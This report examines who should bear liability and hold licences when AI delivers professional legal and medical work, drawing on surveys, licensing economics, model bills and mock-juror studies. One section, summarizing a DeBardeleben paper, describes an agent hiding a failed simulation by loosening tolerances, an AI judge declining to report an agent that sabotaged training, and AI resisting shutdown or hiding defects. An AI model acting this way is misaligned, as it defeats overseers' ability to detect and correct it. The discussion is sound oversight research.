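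One of those three came close to covering a liable company. Woode, De Silva Perera and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in Australia for *Preferences for the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening* (2025). According to a summary on Monash University's *AI and breast screening* page, women cared most about accuracy, wanted clear accountability for errors, and did not want the AI's developers to be the only ones responsible. This is evidence that women would not want a service in which their only recourse is to a software company. It does not show whether they would accept a screening clinic that employed no radiologist but was itself liable.

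In surveys that ask simpler questions, people want a doctor in charge. In *Endoscopist and Patients' Values and Preferences on Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopy* (2026), 75.5% of patients supported using AI to help analyse the images, and 92.3% thought the endoscopist should remain responsible for decisions. The Romanian survey *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry* (2026) let respondents hold more than one party responsible for a wrong AI-assisted diagnosis, and 77.4% named the clinician, 49.5% the developer and 28.3% the institution. Both surveys concerned AI that assists a clinician. People naturally blame a dentist who made the final decision, so these answers do not predict whom they would blame if no dentist had taken part.

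### A clinician's presence and a clinician's liability

A patient may want a doctor in the room for reasons unrelated to compensation. The doctor can notice something that a photograph misses, answer questions, and offer comfort. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, measured how much 3,000 American adults valued a doctor's presence. Respondents imagined visiting a clinic where an AI system diagnoses a rash from a photograph, and chose between pairs of visits at the same price.

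| Feature of the visit | Increase in the chance that people chose it |
|---|---|
| A clinician is present | 18.4 points |
| AI as good as a general practitioner, instead of worse | 19.1 points |
| AI better than a specialist, instead of worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 points |
| Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration | 11.1 points |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known hospital | 11.1 points |
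| Certification by the local hospital | 7.8 points |

A clinician's presence was worth 18.4 points, but other features could make up for its absence. If the effects simply add up, moving from an AI as good as a general practitioner to one better than a specialist is worth 13.4 points, which is less than the clinician. Adding approval by the regulator brings the gain to 24.5 points, so the average respondent would prefer the visit without a clinician. Bracic and colleagues told respondents nothing about who would pay for a mistake, so the 18.4 points may include an expectation that a clinician can be sued, but the study can't show how large that part is.

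People are less willing to see a doctor who uses AI than one who doesn't, even though both are equally liable, so liability is not the main thing they want from a doctor. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,276 adults. Participants rated their willingness to make an appointment at 3.61 points when a physician's portrayal did not mention AI, 3.15 when the physician used AI for treatment, and 3.32 when AI did only administrative work. They also thought the physicians who used AI were less competent and less empathic. Some of the distrust is therefore of AI itself, and a licensed person who takes responsibility for the AI's work does not remove it.

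The surveys also disagree about explanation, another part of accountability. Ploug and colleagues and Toh and colleagues both found that explanation mattered far more than performance. But when members of British citizens' juries had to choose between a more accurate medical AI and a more explainable one, between 86% and 92% chose accuracy, according to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026).

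### What people do without any recourse

When asked in advance, most people say they want someone to be responsible, but many use chatbots whose terms usually leave them with no recourse. Erlei cites consumer reports from 2024 in which 62% to 74% of young American adults used generative AI to manage their finances. One report is from Cleo AI, which sells an AI budgeting app and has an interest in a high number. Erlei also cites several studies showing that people widely use chatbots for health advice.

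Legal advice is the best-studied case. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) showed people in Britain short legal problems with advice from either a lawyer or a language model. In one problem, a neighbour seems about to demolish a house without planning permission and pass it off as an accident. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how willing they would be to act on the advice. When they did not know its source, they were more willing to act on the AI's advice, both in the first experiment with 100 people and in a repeat with 78. In a third experiment, 110 other people distinguished the two kinds of text better than chance.

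The preference for the AI's text shows that an AI system can sound at least as convincing as a lawyer, which makes good advice harder to tell from bad. It does not show that the advice was better, because lay readers cannot judge legal advice. The participants also had no legal problem of their own and nothing at stake. In an earlier survey that Schneiders and colleagues cite, 45% of respondents thought they would probably use a language model for legal advice in future. The share was 58% for tenancy law and 25% for civil disputes.

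A person who asks a chatbot about a rash or a rent increase can still see a doctor or a lawyer afterwards, so asking takes much less trust than letting the chatbot decide. In nine studies that *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* (2025) reviewed, most patients preferred physicians who use AI to either physicians alone or AI alone, though some were willing to trust AI alone if it was more accurate. Earlier research summarized in *From Assistance to Autonomy* (2026) found that people resist advice from algorithms most when the decision has serious consequences, is subjective or concerns their own body.

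### Whether the liable party has to be human

People already ask chatbots everyday, low-stakes questions with nobody liable for the answers, so they do not always need a liable human behind AI-delivered work before they will use it. Erlei's experiment suggests they do not always need one before they will pay, either, because clients bought from a liable AI expert as readily as from a liable person. However, the stakes were small and the guarantee was perfect. A patient relying on a company's promise would have to believe that the company will still exist, and will pay, when a missed tumour comes to light.

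For serious decisions, the claim has more support but needs rewording. Many people say they want a clinician to take part and have the last word, and they do not want a software developer to be the only party they can complain to. None of the surveys asked people to choose among versions of the same AI diagnosis backed by a liable doctor, a liable hospital, an insured AI company or no liable party. The 27 studies in the review by Zhang, Liu and colleagues all used hypothetical choices, and none compared people's answers with what they later did. It is therefore unknown how many patients would pay extra for a human signature if a solvent company already guaranteed the result.

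Money also does not cover every kind of responsibility. In the interviews for *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives* (2026), most patients were concerned with who would help them if an AI prediction was wrong or caused distress. A payment is most of the help anyone can give a client who loses $50,000 over a bad lease, but a patient with a wrong diagnosis needs a new examination and the right treatment. An AI provider can promise those only if it employs clinicians or has an arrangement with a hospital that does.

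## What a professional licence adds, and whether an AI service can hold one

A doctor who treats patients carelessly can lose money, and the state can also withdraw their medical licence. Practising medicine without a licence is illegal. An AI provider that offers its clients only compensation risks no comparable penalty, and medical boards license people rather than software companies.

A professional licence requires people to show competence before they practise, usually through a degree and an exam. The regulator can suspend or revoke it, and nobody may sell the service without one. Svorny (1997), in *Licensing, Market Entry Regulation*, contrasts licensing with certification, which tells clients who has met a standard but leaves everyone else free to compete. In most US states, for example, anyone may prepare tax returns for money, but only people who have met the state's requirements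 may call themselves certified public accountants.

| | Tests competence before practice | Regulator can revoke it | Closes the market to others | Compensates the client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Certification | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Legal liability | No | No | No | Yes |

Legal liability begins only after harm has occurred. A regulator can refuse to license an incompetent applicant before they take on any clients, and can act on a pattern of complaints even if no client has won a case.

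### Why economists disagree about licences

Kenneth Arrow argued in 1963 that patients are so uncertain about medical care that an ordinary market cannot reassure them, and he saw medical licensing as one of society's responses. As Svorny points out, even Arrow expected this to work only "insofar as this is possible". Milton Friedman had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier. In a passage quoted in the Cato Institute's *Beyond Medical Licensure*, he argued that licensing had reduced the quantity and quality of medical practice, raised its price and slowed the development of medical technology. He thought patients choose doctors on the advice of friends, family and other doctors, and that states should abolish the licensing requirement. *Licensing Doctors*, a review of the specialist literature, reports that economists generally see medical licensing as a cartel-like limit on entry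 that benefits doctors at patients' expense.

Hayne Leland showed in 1979 how a minimum standard can improve a market in which clients cannot tell good work from bad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three lawyers do work worth 40, 80 and 100 to a client. They could earn 30, 65 and 85 in other jobs, and will practise only if the price is at least that high. Clients cannot tell them apart, so they pay what the work is worth on average. With all three in the market the price is about 73, and the best lawyer leaves. The price then falls to 60, and the middle one leaves too. Only the worst lawyer remains, doing work worth 10 more than the lawyer could earn elsewhere. If the state bans the worst lawyer, the price is 90, the other two stay, and their work is worth 30 more in total than they could earn elsewhere.

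Leland also warned that a profession that sets its own standard will tend to set it too high. In the example, the best lawyer earns 5 more than in another job when two lawyers share the market, and 15 more when alone in it. The best lawyer would so like the state to ban the middle lawyer as well, although this would cut the total gain from 30 to 15.

Certification does better than a ban here. If the state only told clients which lawyers met the standard, clients would pay 90 for a certified lawyer and 40 for the uncertified one, and the total gain would be 40. Svorny makes this point about Leland's argument and about a related one that Carl Shapiro published in 1986. In Shapiro's model, training lowers the cost of good work, but professionals train too little if clients cannot see their training. A licence can force them to train more, which helps clients who care most about quality and hurts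 those who wanted something cheaper. But a certificate can also show clients who has trained.

Svorny finds three arguments that favour a licence over a certificate. Bad work can harm outsiders, as when a doctor lets an infection spread. Some people cannot choose well for themselves. A licence also gives its holder a reason to behave well.

### Licences and brands as bonds

A professional licence works as a bond, something valuable that its owner forfeits for breaking a promise. Lawyers who lose their licence lose the use of years of training and the extra income that comes from limited competition. Suppose a licence lets a lawyer earn $40,000 a year more than any other job would, for another 20 years. At an interest rate of 5%, that is worth about $500,000 today. The $50 second check from the contract example costs the lawyer $5,000 a year on 100 contracts. Skipping the check for a year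 is therefore profitable unless it raises the chance of losing the licence by more than 1 percentage point.

The barriers to entry that Friedman complained about help make the bond valuable. If anyone could get a licence in a week, losing it would be a minor penalty.

The bond also works only if regulators act on bad work, and they have rarely done so. According to *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, state medical boards disciplined about 0.06% of doctors a year in the mid-1960s and 0.14% in 1981, and the rate had increased eightfold by the mid-1990s. These are averages over careful and careless doctors, so a careless one ran a higher risk. But discipline often stops short of revocation, and much of it has little to do with the quality of work. A 1986 US government report cited by Svorny found that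 most cases concerned improper prescribing or doctors' own abuse of drugs and alcohol. In the 1980s, the Antwerp Bar mostly punished lawyers for things like drunk driving, unpaid debts and failing to answer the bar association promptly.

A company without a licence can offer its reputation as a bond instead. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued in 1981 that a firm charging more than its costs will keep its promises as long as its future profits are worth more than what it could gain by cheating until customers notice. Advertising and other brand spending serve the same purpose, because the money is wasted if customers leave.

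Suppose an AI provider earns $5 on each of 100,000 contract reviews a year and could save $1 per review by skipping a check. At a discount rate of 10%, its future profits are worth $5 million, and skipping the check saves $100,000 a year. The provider has a reason to make the check if skipping it creates more than a 2% chance each year of losing the business. If competition cuts the profit to 50 cents per review, the business is worth only $500,000, and the threshold rises to 20%. The number of clients doesn't affect the threshold, because the saving and the future profits both grow with it. The profit per review does, and cheap AI services in a competitive market may earn little. A company such as Google has more at stake, since a scandal over its legal advice could hurt its other products.

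Clients also punish only the failures they notice, and this weakness of reputation is particularly serious for credence goods. In the experiment by Dulleck and colleagues, letting clients recognize sellers did not reduce undertreatment. A regulator that can demand records can look for failures that clients have not noticed.

### What licences are worth to clients

In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2022) estimated the effects of licensing by comparing states that license an occupation with states that do not. For example, Minnesota licenses dental assistants but Wisconsin does not. Kleiner and Soltas used a government survey that has asked workers about licences since 2015, and allowed for general differences between states and between occupations. They found that when an occupation goes from wholly unlicensed to wholly licensed, wages rise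 by 15%, weekly hours rise by 3% and employment falls by 29%. Young workers also enter the occupation about 1.1 years later.

Consumers pay higher prices for licensed work, but they also value it more, which offsets about 80% of the increase. For workers, higher wages offset only about 60% of the cost of the extra training. Licensing reduces the value the occupation creates by about 12%, with workers bearing 70% of the loss and consumers 30%. The result for workers depends on the employment estimate, which is the least stable one. That estimate shrinks to about 8% and is no longer statistically significant when Kleiner and Soltas compare only similar occupations within a state.

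These results do not apply directly to doctors and lawyers, because every state licenses them, leaving no unlicensed states to compare. But Kleiner and Soltas found that consumers value licences more in occupations that more states license. If that pattern extends to doctors and lawyers, a licence raises what people will pay for their services by about 50%, enough to justify its costs. This estimate extrapolates beyond the data. It also assumes that what people pay measures what the service is worth to them, which is doubtful when they cannot judge the work.

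Customers do not always pay much attention to licences. Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (*Consumer Protection in an Online World*, 2024) studied transactions on a large online platform for home improvement services, which showed customers a professional's reviews and whether the platform had verified a licence. Reviews affected demand more than licences did, and some evidence suggested that customers treated the two as substitutes. An independent consumer survey gave similar results. Stricter state licensing rules were associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with more demand or more satisfied customers.

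Home repair is easier to judge than a diagnosis, because a customer can see whether the tap still drips. Reviews of a contract service would mostly describe its speed and politeness, so clients would learn little from them about missed clauses. The findings are still a reason not to license every AI service used in professional work. For a service that fills in standard forms, a licence would probably cost clients more than it was worth to them.

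### Testing carries over to AI, but discipline does not

An AI service is easier to test than a person in some ways. A lawyer usually takes the bar exam at the start of a career and may then practise for forty years without retaking it. A regulator could test an AI service on thousands of past cases with known answers, and repeat the test for every new version. If the service makes no mistakes on 300 test contracts, the regulator can be about 95% confident that its error rate on contracts of that kind is below 1%.

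However, the test has to consist of the actual work. Examiners assume that a person who can answer questions about leases can also notice that a client has forgotten to mention a sublet, but they cannot assume this of an AI system. A provider could also train its system on the test, so the regulator would need to use unpublished cases.

*Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice*, an article in the *McGill Law Journal*, draws a similar distinction between testing and discipline. It finds the purpose of licensing, to ensure competence, fully compatible with AI, and argues that a system that advises people without supervision should need a licence before it does so. Professional discipline fits less well, because the threat of a sanction makes a human adviser follow the profession's standards but is unlikely to change how a machine-learning system behaves.

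DeBardeleben (2026) argues in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that people trust human operators partly because operators know before they act that misconduct can damage their future. An AI system has no career or professional standing to lose. Its owners can retrain it, restrict it or shut it down, but the consequences of a mistake fall on them, not on the system that chose the action. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, writes mainly about AI agents that run scientific computing, but the reasoning applies to professional work too.

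DeBardeleben gives the example of an agent asked to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could get the simulation to finish by loosening a tolerance or dropping a diagnostic, which would hide the evidence that something was wrong. A scientist tempted to do the same knows that the shortcut might be discovered later. The agent may have learned in training not to take the shortcut, or a monitor may block it, but the agent has nothing of its own to lose.

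One way to supply accountability is to hold the company responsible, as we do with autopilots and medical devices. DeBardeleben accepts much of this but argues that liability only determines who pays after a bad action, so something still has to prevent the action. The paper therefore recommends that the system that proposes an action should never be the only one to approve and audit it. A separate reviewer can also fail. In simulations that Anthropic ran, an AI judge declined to report an agent that had sabotaged a training run, because the judge shared the agent's objection to the run.

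DeBardeleben warns that an AI system with a strong interest in its own survival might resist being shut down, or hide its defects to keep its authority. This is a risk of giving AI systems something to lose, even though that might seem a more direct way to make them accountable.

Sanctions can deter a company's managers but not its AI system, and in professional services this difference matters more for single mistakes than for deliberate undertreatment. Managers decide in advance, for all clients, whether every lease gets a second check. Because they have money and careers at stake, the threat of a sanction against the company can influence that decision before anyone is harmed. The threat does not affect a system that takes a shortcut on one particular lease, where fear of discipline might have made a junior lawyer hesitate. But fear also gives human professionals a reason to hide mistakes.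 A company that finds a mistake in its AI system can correct every copy, whereas disciplining one doctor does not retrain the others.

### Proposals to license the company

If the useful sanctions fall on the company, the company is also the natural holder of a licence. The most detailed proposal is *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures from the Cicero Institute, an American think tank. It would create a new kind of health care provider, a company licensed to deliver care through AI.

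| Subject | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Competence | Match or exceed a reasonably careful human in the same specialty |
| Insurance | Carry cover like a human specialist's, allowing for the number of patients, for example $1 million per claim and $3 million in total |
| Surety bond | Provide a guarantee of at least $50,000 for claims and failures that insurance does not cover |
| People | Name a licensed doctor as medical director, and submit to criminal background checks on anyone who owns 10% or more |
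| Records | Keep a copy of every version of the system's logic for two years |
| Conduct | Act solely in the patient's best clinical interest, tell patients that they are dealing with AI, and show no advertising during care |

Every licence would have a class and a level. Class A would cover services that rely on the state's authority over medical practice, class B would cover software that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared, and class C would cover coaching, therapy and monitoring without diagnosis. The level would depend on how independently the system acts. A fully autonomous system would always need a licence, while one that only provides information never would.

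New companies would normally start with a two-year provisional licence, during which the state could limit the number of patients or require doctors to review a certain number of cases. To get a full licence, a company would have to show that its results at least matched the human standard. It would then report its performance every year, and the state could suspend the licence if safety got worse.

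The company would owe its patients a professional duty of care, and they could sue it for a breach. The medical director would not automatically be liable for what the system does. The bill would therefore create a provider that could lose both its money and its licence even when no individual clinician is responsible for the case, a possibility that the argument for a liable human rules out.

Companies would need the licence in only part of the market. Someone could still ask a general chatbot about a chronic condition, because the bill exempts AI that gives information and AI that advises on non-critical conditions. Exempt companies could apply for a licence voluntarily, for example to bill insurers, and for them it would work as a certificate.

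State programmes would normally pay for results or pay a fixed amount per patient, rather than a fee for each service. A fixed amount removes the motive to overtreat but rewards undertreatment, since the company keeps whatever it does not spend on care. The annual performance reports and the threat of lawsuits would have to counteract the incentive to undertreat.

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an association of state legislators, has posted the same text under the title *Clinical AI Services Act*. It is a member's draft and becomes ALEC policy only if the organization's legislators approve it. The Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766* is very similar and adds fines of up to $1,000 a day for each violation. Its insurance rule is weaker, because it requires only the cover required of a human specialist and does not mention scale. If a specialist saw 3,000 patients a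 year and an AI provider saw 300,000, with the same policy and error rate, the AI provider would have a hundred times as many claims to pay from the same sum.

In August 2026 CLEAR, the international association of licensing regulators, published *Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"*, which summarizes an opinion piece opposing the licensing of algorithms. The piece instead proposes duties for organizations that develop and use AI for professional purposes, including accuracy tests, human oversight, record-keeping and liability for foreseeable harm. The State of Utah, where AI systems already renew some prescriptions in pilot programmes, says in slides that there is still no framework for judging such systems' competence, scope or oversight, and no standard way to report near misses.

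### Objections to licensing AI companies

The consumer group Public Citizen (2026), in a letter supporting the Utah medical board's call to suspend those pilots, objected among other things that disciplinary review becomes much harder without reliable logs of what the system did and why. The model bill partly addresses this by requiring companies to keep each version of their system, so that an investigator can replay a decision. But it exempts components the company cannot access, with general-purpose language models given as an example. A start-up that runs on another company's model could therefore keep its own instructions and still be unable to reproduce a diagnosis. The Iowa bill has no such exemption, but its two-year retention period starts when a version first comes into use. A patient treated in the twentieth month could have only four months to complain before the company may delete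 the version.

New versions of a model are also a problem for testing. Both bills require a company to report every year, but neither expressly requires it to repeat the tests when it changes its model. A service that no longer matched the specifications the company had submitted would fall outside its permitted scope, but this could be enforced only if someone noticed the mismatch.

Public Citizen also objects to terms such as "AI doctor", which may lead patients to believe that software has a physician's licence, judgment and duties. Both bills forbid companies to claim a licence they do not hold, and require an autonomous service to tell patients that it has no routine human oversight. But a true claim could also mislead. The required notice says that the state has licensed the provider, and patients may assume that this licence means as much as a doctor's. A temporary licence would mean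 less, because the company could practise before any regulator had judged its competence. The company receives one if the state does not decide on a complete application within 90 days, or 120 in some cases, and the company swears that it meets the requirements.

The letter's third objection is that technology officials should not override medical boards on questions of medical practice. Supporters of the bills reply that boards protect the income of existing professionals, and the history of medical licensing gives this claim some support. Under the model bill, no other board could discipline a doctor merely for relying on a licensed AI service. Any new rule that materially restricted AI providers would need a two-thirds vote of a special advisory board and evidence of a risk to patients.

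That voting rule could protect different interests. The nine-member advisory board has four health professionals, one representative of the public, and four experts in fields such as health technology, AI and patient safety. A restriction needs six votes, so the four experts could block it even if all the other members wanted it. The same is true of Iowa's eleven-member board. The state could still suspend an individual company without a vote, but if that company's failure revealed a weakness that others shared, the four experts could block a general rule against it.

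Licensing would also protect AI companies that already hold a licence from competition. The required insurance, tests and reports cost a small provider about as much as a large one, so they favour large companies and may leave clients with few providers to choose from. That may be justified for autonomous diagnosis, where one faulty system can harm thousands of patients before any of them complains. For work on an ordinary lease, a voluntary certificate based on the same tests would give clients most of the information a licence would, without keeping uncertified providers out of the market.

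## The human professional who signs for the AI's work

An AI provider doesn't need its own licence if a licensed person approves everything its system produces. This is the usual arrangement in late 2026. The system drafts a contract review, a scan report or a tax return, and a lawyer, doctor or accountant checks the draft, signs it and carries the liability.

Solon and McBurney, writing for the accountancy body ACCA, describe interviews with senior managers and partners at 11 professional service firms. Many interviewees followed a 20-60-20 rule, in which people frame the problem, AI does the middle 60% of the task, and people judge the result. Interviewees thought that clients pay for human insight and accountability, and that firms could not justify high fees for advice that came mostly from AI. Partners who charge those fees have an interest in believing this. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026),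 in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, use theory to describe a similar arrangement, which they call a sandwich, with human intentions before the machine's work and human checking after it. They expect human checking to become thin and overloaded, because AI work gets cheaper much faster than checking does.

### What the signature gives the client

When a professional signs for the AI's work, the client can sue someone who is easy to find, usually insured, and at risk of losing a licence. If a law firm uses AI and misses a clause, the client does not have to work out whether the fault lay with the model developer, the AI provider or the lawyer, because the lawyer owes the client careful work regardless of the tools used.

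The signer may also catch errors, so a signature can add competence as well as accountability. But the client sees only the signature and can't tell whether the signer spent an hour reading the work or ten seconds. A professional who charges for a review without doing one is overcharging, and the client is no more likely to notice than with any other credence good. LLRX reports a warning from the legal writer Mike Whelan Jr. that a lawyer's accountability has to rest on real judgment, not on a rubber stamp or a "moral crumple zone" for a machine's output.

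### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they barely control fails. The person protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the passengers.

Suppose an AI start-up employs a lawyer to approve its contract reviews. The start-up chooses the model and sets a daily quota, and the lawyer can change neither. When the system misses a clause and the lawyer approves the review, the client sues the lawyer, the bar association disciplines the lawyer, and the start-up hires another one. The client may get some money back, but the loss falls mainly on the lawyer, who could do least to prevent the next mistake. The managers could slow the pace of reviews or add a second check, but they have little reason to do so.

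Some evidence suggests that people blame the professional who uses an AI system more than its vendor. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) quotes Johns Hopkins researchers who wrote that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people see the operator as controlling the technology. They noted that physicians consistently looked more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

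The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, has responded with a framework that divides liability among physicians, developers and health systems (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). It also wants laws that shield clinicians when AI products harm patients. Such a shield would benefit doctors, but by itself it would leave some patients with nobody to compensate them, so the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance.

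Elish's idea of the crumple zone fits best where the signer lacks the time, the information or the authority to reject the AI's work. Not every professional who signs is in that position. A lawyer in private practice can refuse to sign, take longer over a difficult lease, or stop using the tool, and the client pays the lawyer partly for accepting the risk. A lawyer who had time to read the AI's work and didn't is careless.

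### What Utah would count as real review

Utah has tried to turn these conditions into law. On November 24, 2026, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted draft legislation on clinical AI for comment. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a newsletter article, sets out the draft's main terms. Under the draft, meaningful review means that a licensed provider evaluates each output for the particular patient before the patient receives it, and has the authority to change or reject it. The draft also rules out five practices, which have close parallels in legal work.

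| Practice that does not count | What it would look like for contract reviews |
|---|---|
| Checking a sample of the outputs | A lawyer reads one review in ten |
| Checking after the output has reached the patient | A lawyer reads the review after the client has it |
| Confirming only that the system ran or that a form is complete | A lawyer checks that every heading has text under it |
| Letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it | The review goes out at five o'clock if no lawyer objects |
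| Review by a clinician with too many outputs, too little time or too little information | A lawyer approves hundreds of reviews a day |

In Utah, an AI system that diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, and patients could sue whoever controls it for malpractice. Hospitals would have to write down, for each AI tool, when a clinician must review or overrule it. They also could not require clinicians to use the tool as a condition of employment, which would give clinicians some of the power to refuse that people in a crumple zone lack.

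The draft would affect Doctronic, which runs one of Utah's prescription-renewal pilots. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, describes a plan in which a physician checks the first 250 renewals in each drug class and someone then checks a random sample of about 10%. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that the pilot was still in its initial phase in November, with a licensed practitioner authorizing every request. Once the pilot moves to sampling, its oversight will no longer meet the draft's definition. Sampling would still let the company and the state estimate how often the system errs, but it would protect only the patients in the sample.

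Full review is expensive relative to the $4 Doctronic charges per renewal. If a doctor's time costs $3 a minute, that covers 80 seconds. Utah's medical licensing board, which recommended suspending the pilot in April, argued that renewals require clinical reassessment. No doctor can reassess a patient in 80 seconds. But Tanner points out that patients may struggle to see a clinician just to renew a medicine, especially where providers are scarce. Without a limited review, those patients may face a gap in treatment.

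The definition covers the conditions for review but not its results, so a clinician with plenty of time and full information could meet it and still approve everything. It also sets no number for "too many". A regulator could avoid both problems by secretly adding known errors to the reviewer's queue and counting how many the reviewer catches.

### How much review a signature needs

The contract example shows when a signature stops adding competence. Without any review, the clauses the AI service misses cost clients an average of $500 per contract (1% of $50,000). Suppose a lawyer whose time costs $5 a minute reviews the AI's work before signing. The share of missed clauses the lawyer catches is invented, like the other numbers, but the way it varies with review time is plausible. A glance catches nothing, because the AI's report reads well and the missed clause isn't in it.

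| Minutes per contract | Contracts in an eight-hour day | Cost of the lawyer's time | Missed clauses caught | Average loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | $5 | None | $0 |
| 10 | 48 | $50 | 20% | $100 |
| 30 | 16 | $150 | 60% | $300 |
| 60 | 8 | $300 | 80% | $400 |

Thirty minutes is the best of these choices. It costs $150, prevents $300 of losses and cuts the error rate from 1% to 0.4%. The next half hour costs another $150 and prevents only $100 more.

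The one-minute signature leaves the error rate at 1% but gives clients someone to compensate them for errors. If clients recover 60% of their losses, as in the earlier example, the signature is worth $300 on average to each client, and an insurer could sell the same coverage without the lawyer. At 480 contracts a day, the lawyer would also take on about $144,000 of expected claims each day, which few individual lawyers' policies would cover for long.

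A lawyer who paid those claims personally would choose the 30-minute review, because time and payouts together come to $270 per contract, compared with $305 for a one-minute signature. But lawyers have insurance, and with these numbers, a signer who bears less than 45% of clients' losses does best by signing after a minute, unless the insurer checks how long reviews take or the signer worries about their licence or reputation.

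Better AI weakens the case for review too. If the AI's error rate falls below 0.5%, no review in the table prevents losses greater than its cost, so the client should prefer an unreviewed contract with a guarantee. The threshold is much lower when the stakes are high. On a $5 million contract, the half-hour review pays for itself until the error rate falls to 0.005%.

A reviewer can also introduce errors. The 30-minute review removes errors from 0.6% of contracts, but it adds no competence if the lawyer wrongly "corrects" the AI and causes equally costly errors in another 0.6%.

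### Overruling the AI and being wrong

A reviewer adds competence only by sometimes disagreeing with the AI, and disagreeing carries a legal risk. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested this with mock jurors for a paper published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer on a scan and was being sued. Bernstein and colleagues varied what the jurors learned about AI. The 652 people who read the brain bleed case answered as follows.

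| What jurors read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | 56.3% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | About 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| The AI flagged it, and jurors learned that half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |

A radiologist who overruled a correct AI fared much worse than one who had no AI. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the tumour. Agreeing with an AI that was also wrong seems to have helped the radiologist slightly, but each group had only about 130 people, so the 6-point difference could easily be chance.

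These verdicts give professionals a reason to go along with an AI even when they think it is mistaken. A radiologist who correctly dismisses a false alarm spares the patient a needless follow-up scan, and nobody notices. One who wrongly dismisses a true alarm faces a 73% chance of losing in front of these jurors. The legally safest course is to order the scan every time, which is overtreatment. Bernstein calls it defensive medicine, and co-author Grayson Baird says it causes patients anxiety and discomfort.

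The jurors may have been reasonable, though. A radiologist who misses a bleed after an AI flags it has arguably been more careless than one who had no warning. Ignoring a warning is easier to excuse when such warnings are often wrong, so on this reading the jurors responded sensibly when they learned that half the flags were false. The data also fit Bernstein's less flattering explanation, that people tend to think AI gets everything right until someone tells them otherwise.

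A follow-up published in *Nature Health* in March 2026 suggests that the order of work matters. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 mock jurors read one of two versions of the brain bleed case. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand without the AI. The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, so the experiment shows that the extra reading made jurors less likely to fault the radiologist, but not whether it helps patients. The extra reading also takes time that a busy department may not have.

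Overruling an AI is not always so risky. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, told participants about a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy. The hospital's AI system had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had either followed or overruled it. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The 1,202 Americans gave these average ratings.

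| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's agreement added 0.42 points for either dose. Doctors who overruled the AI to follow standard practice therefore scored about the same as doctors who followed the AI's advice to depart from it (5.03 and 5.16). Doctors who went against both the AI and standard practice fared worst.

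The researchers also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed experts. These physicians were more lenient overall, but they too rated the nonstandard dose lower when the AI had advised against it (5.31) than when the AI had recommended it (about 6). Leaving the verdict to experts would not remove the pressure on physicians to agree with the AI.

The participants judged hypothetical cases without hearing opposing experts or arguing with other jurors, and a defence lawyer in a real trial would certainly bring up the AI's false alarms. Evidence from real trials is scarce because most malpractice cases settle privately, and Bettelheim reports few precedents. For now, the best protection for a professional who overrules an AI is an opinion recorded before seeing the AI's, a reason grounded in standard practice, and evidence of the system's error rates.

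### AI-related claims against lawyers

*AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* (Snape, 2026) reports that 7 of 13 insurers that sell lawyers professional liability cover, also called errors and omissions (E&O) cover, saw an increase in AI-related claims over the past year. Eileen Garczynski of EPIC, the insurance broker that ran the survey, says that in earlier years insurers worried about AI but saw no claims from it. In her view, the rules have not changed and lawyers remain fully responsible for their work.

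This is weak evidence that AI makes legal work worse. An increase from almost nothing can be small, and the survey results as reported don't include the number of claims or the amounts paid. The share of legal professionals who use generative AI for work rose from 31% to 69% in a year, so claims would have increased even if each use had become somewhat safer.

The claims do show that the signature gives clients someone to seek payment from. The best-known failures are court filings with invented citations. Looking up a case takes a few minutes, so these filings also suggest that some lawyers sign without reading. According to Snape, Rhode Island's Supreme Court told lawyers in June 2026 to check every citation and legal claim from an AI system before filing it. That rule doesn't help lawyers find arguments the AI left out, because those have no citation to look up.

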